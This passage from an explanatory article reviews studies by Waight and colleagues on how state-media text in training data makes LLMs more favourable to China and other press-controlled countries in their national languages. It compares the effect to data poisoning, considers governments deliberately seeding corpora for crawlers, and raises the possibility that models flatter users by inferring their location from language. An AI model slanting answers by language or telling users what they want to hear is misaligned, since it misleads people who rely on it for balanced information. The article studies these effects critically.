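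Such questions are uncommon in WildChat. The team estimated that 1.7% of the dataset's Chinese conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those prompts asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay. About 30% asked for information or an opinion, which is roughly one Chinese conversation in 200. The effect could still reach many people, because chatbots have so many users and because someone who asks for an essay on party policy will also receive the model's account of it.

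### Thirty-seven countries

If a controlled press caused the gap for China, a similar gap should appear in other countries with a controlled press. The final study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Most Turkmen speakers live in Turkmenistan, for example, so its government has a good deal of control over the text available in Turkmen. The team asked four models about each country's institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

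In countries with a less free press, the models tended to be more favourable about the country in its national language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national language was slightly less favourable. The pattern generally disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country. When the team still asked about the speakers' own country but replaced English with another comparison language, the pattern held with Spanish, and with Chinese for three of the four models.

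This is some evidence against the idea that people everywhere write kindly about their own country, since that would apply to Swedish as much as to Turkmen. But it is still a correlation among 37 countries, only six of which are in the worst category for press freedom. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online. The paper's checks vary the measure of press freedom, the judge and the comparison language, but they don't adjust for wealth or the amount of online text.

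Questions about leaders showed much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models, even though leaders are among the subjects that state media cover most carefully. Waight and colleagues suggest that Claude avoids judging political figures. This is plausible and, if so, the developer's choices can hide the effect the study is trying to measure.

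### Could something else explain the gap?

Favourable sentiment in ordinary Chinese writing is probably part of the explanation, since even the filtered web pages moved Llama's answers in China's favour. The extra effect of scripted news is the best evidence that sentiment isn't the whole explanation. But sentiment and state influence are hard to separate. Censors who delete criticism make the remaining text more favourable even if ordinary people wrote all of it, and people may sincerely repeat slogans they learned from the news.

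Post-training is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models more on balanced political answers in English than in Chinese. Or a model may have learned to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and to treat Chinese as a sign that a user lives in China. The Llama experiment shows that pretraining text can create a slant when post-training is the same for every version, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o came from pretraining text. The 37-country pattern is some evidence against simple flattery, because a model that flattered users would presumably flatter Swedish users too.

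Translation could affect both the questions and the judging. A Chinese word for "autocrat" may have a different tone from the English one. The control questions used the same wording about other countries, which should expose any general difference in tone. The team showed the judge each pair of answers once in each language, so both answers were translated equally often. In the 37-country study, the results for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language.

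A model used as a judge might share the slant of the model it is judging, and the paper answers this objection more fully than any other. The best evidence against it is that nine human assistants got a result for GPT-3.5 close to GPT-4o's. The team also had three people label a sample of the larger test, and using those labels to correct the model's judgements changed little. When GPT-4o replaced Claude 3 Opus as the judge of the Claude models in the 37-country study, the results were again very similar.

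In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers, Waight and colleagues write that their research explains "part of why" a model's political answers differ between languages. That describes the evidence better than the abstract in Nature, which states without qualification that government control of the media already influences models through their training data.

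A different criticism, from the blog flyingpenguin, is that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda would also fit American national stories told in English. This is a fair warning about the baseline. The tests measure the gap between two answers, not the accuracy of either, so a favourable English answer about the United States would not register as bias. Waight and colleagues say that any large institution could have this kind of influence. But the Llama experiment tested articles that a government department wrote and newspapers printed as their own, which are different from popular national myths.

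### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. In the *Model Audit*, all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces dependence on any single judge. The *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers for countries where the press is less free. The same team ran the repeat tests, which don't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

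The new tests drop any question that a model refused to answer in either language. The main audit instead sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost, so a model that refused more often in English would have looked more favourable in Chinese. Dropping these questions avoids that bias but can leave an unrepresentative set. In the international test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

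According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were explicitly instructed to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring now also accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies have more chances to contain one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a language gap is a poor measure of bias. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, which looks better than GPT-3.5's result, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. The *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language. It gives each model a strength, so that a model with strength *a* gives a more favourable answer than one with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).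 On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the strength of the average entry, so it would give the more favourable answer about 98% of the time against that entry.

DeepSeek is a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, so its model's answers may reflect deliberate post-training as well as the corpus. The comparison can't separate the two, but it does show that a developer could close the language gap by making a model equally biased in every language.

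### Persuasion that was not aimed at a model

Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning, except that "it does not necessarily require intent". They believe the influence on AI has so far been indirect and unintentional, and worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose.

The scripted articles are an example of corpus composition, not a data attack. They appeared between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. The department that wrote them was trying to persuade human readers, and would have published the same text if nobody had ever built a chatbot.

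This is nevertheless the hardest case for the division between attacks and ordinary data, because the scripts have nearly every other feature of an attack. A single organisation wrote them to change people's beliefs, concealed its authorship behind the names of many newspapers, and repeated the same phrases on a huge scale. An investigator who found this pattern in a corpus would be right to suspect a coordinated campaign, but might wrongly conclude that it targeted a language model.

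The reports' wording can blur this distinction. The Nature paper warns that models may "launder" a state's rhetoric, and the headline of *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) uses the same word. It accurately describes the effect on readers, who see the government's view without the government's name. But "launder" also implies intent, and none of the six studies shows anyone doing this to a model on purpose.

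The same mechanism seems to work for text that isn't propaganda. In a small additional study, Waight and colleagues asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive various vaccines. The models most often gave the American schedule. When a country's official advice differed from that schedule, the models were more likely to give the local answer if most speakers of the language lived in that country. The models had apparently learned the consistent advice that health ministries had published for parents.

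People who spread the same text can also have different intentions. Some owners of the unofficial sites may have copied a slogan because they believed it, as the grandfather in Eastmere did, and others because it was the normal way to write about politics.

A developer who wants a less slanted model can remove the matched text, whatever its writers intended. But that would remove accurate reports of interest rates and rocket launches, and a model can't explain the party's position without having been trained on it. Removal also can't restore what censors deleted. If a developer trained two models, one with the 3.1 million matched documents and one without, the difference between them would measure the effect of the text the state added, but not the effect of criticism that never reached the web, because no corpus contains it.

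The writers' aim matters to anyone who wants to accuse the Chinese government of attacking AI systems, and it may become harder to establish. Officials can now read in Nature that their scripts probably affect American chatbots. If they keep publishing the same articles partly for that reason, the change in aim would show only in outside evidence, such as a directive telling editors to keep their archives free and open to crawlers so that AI companies will collect them.
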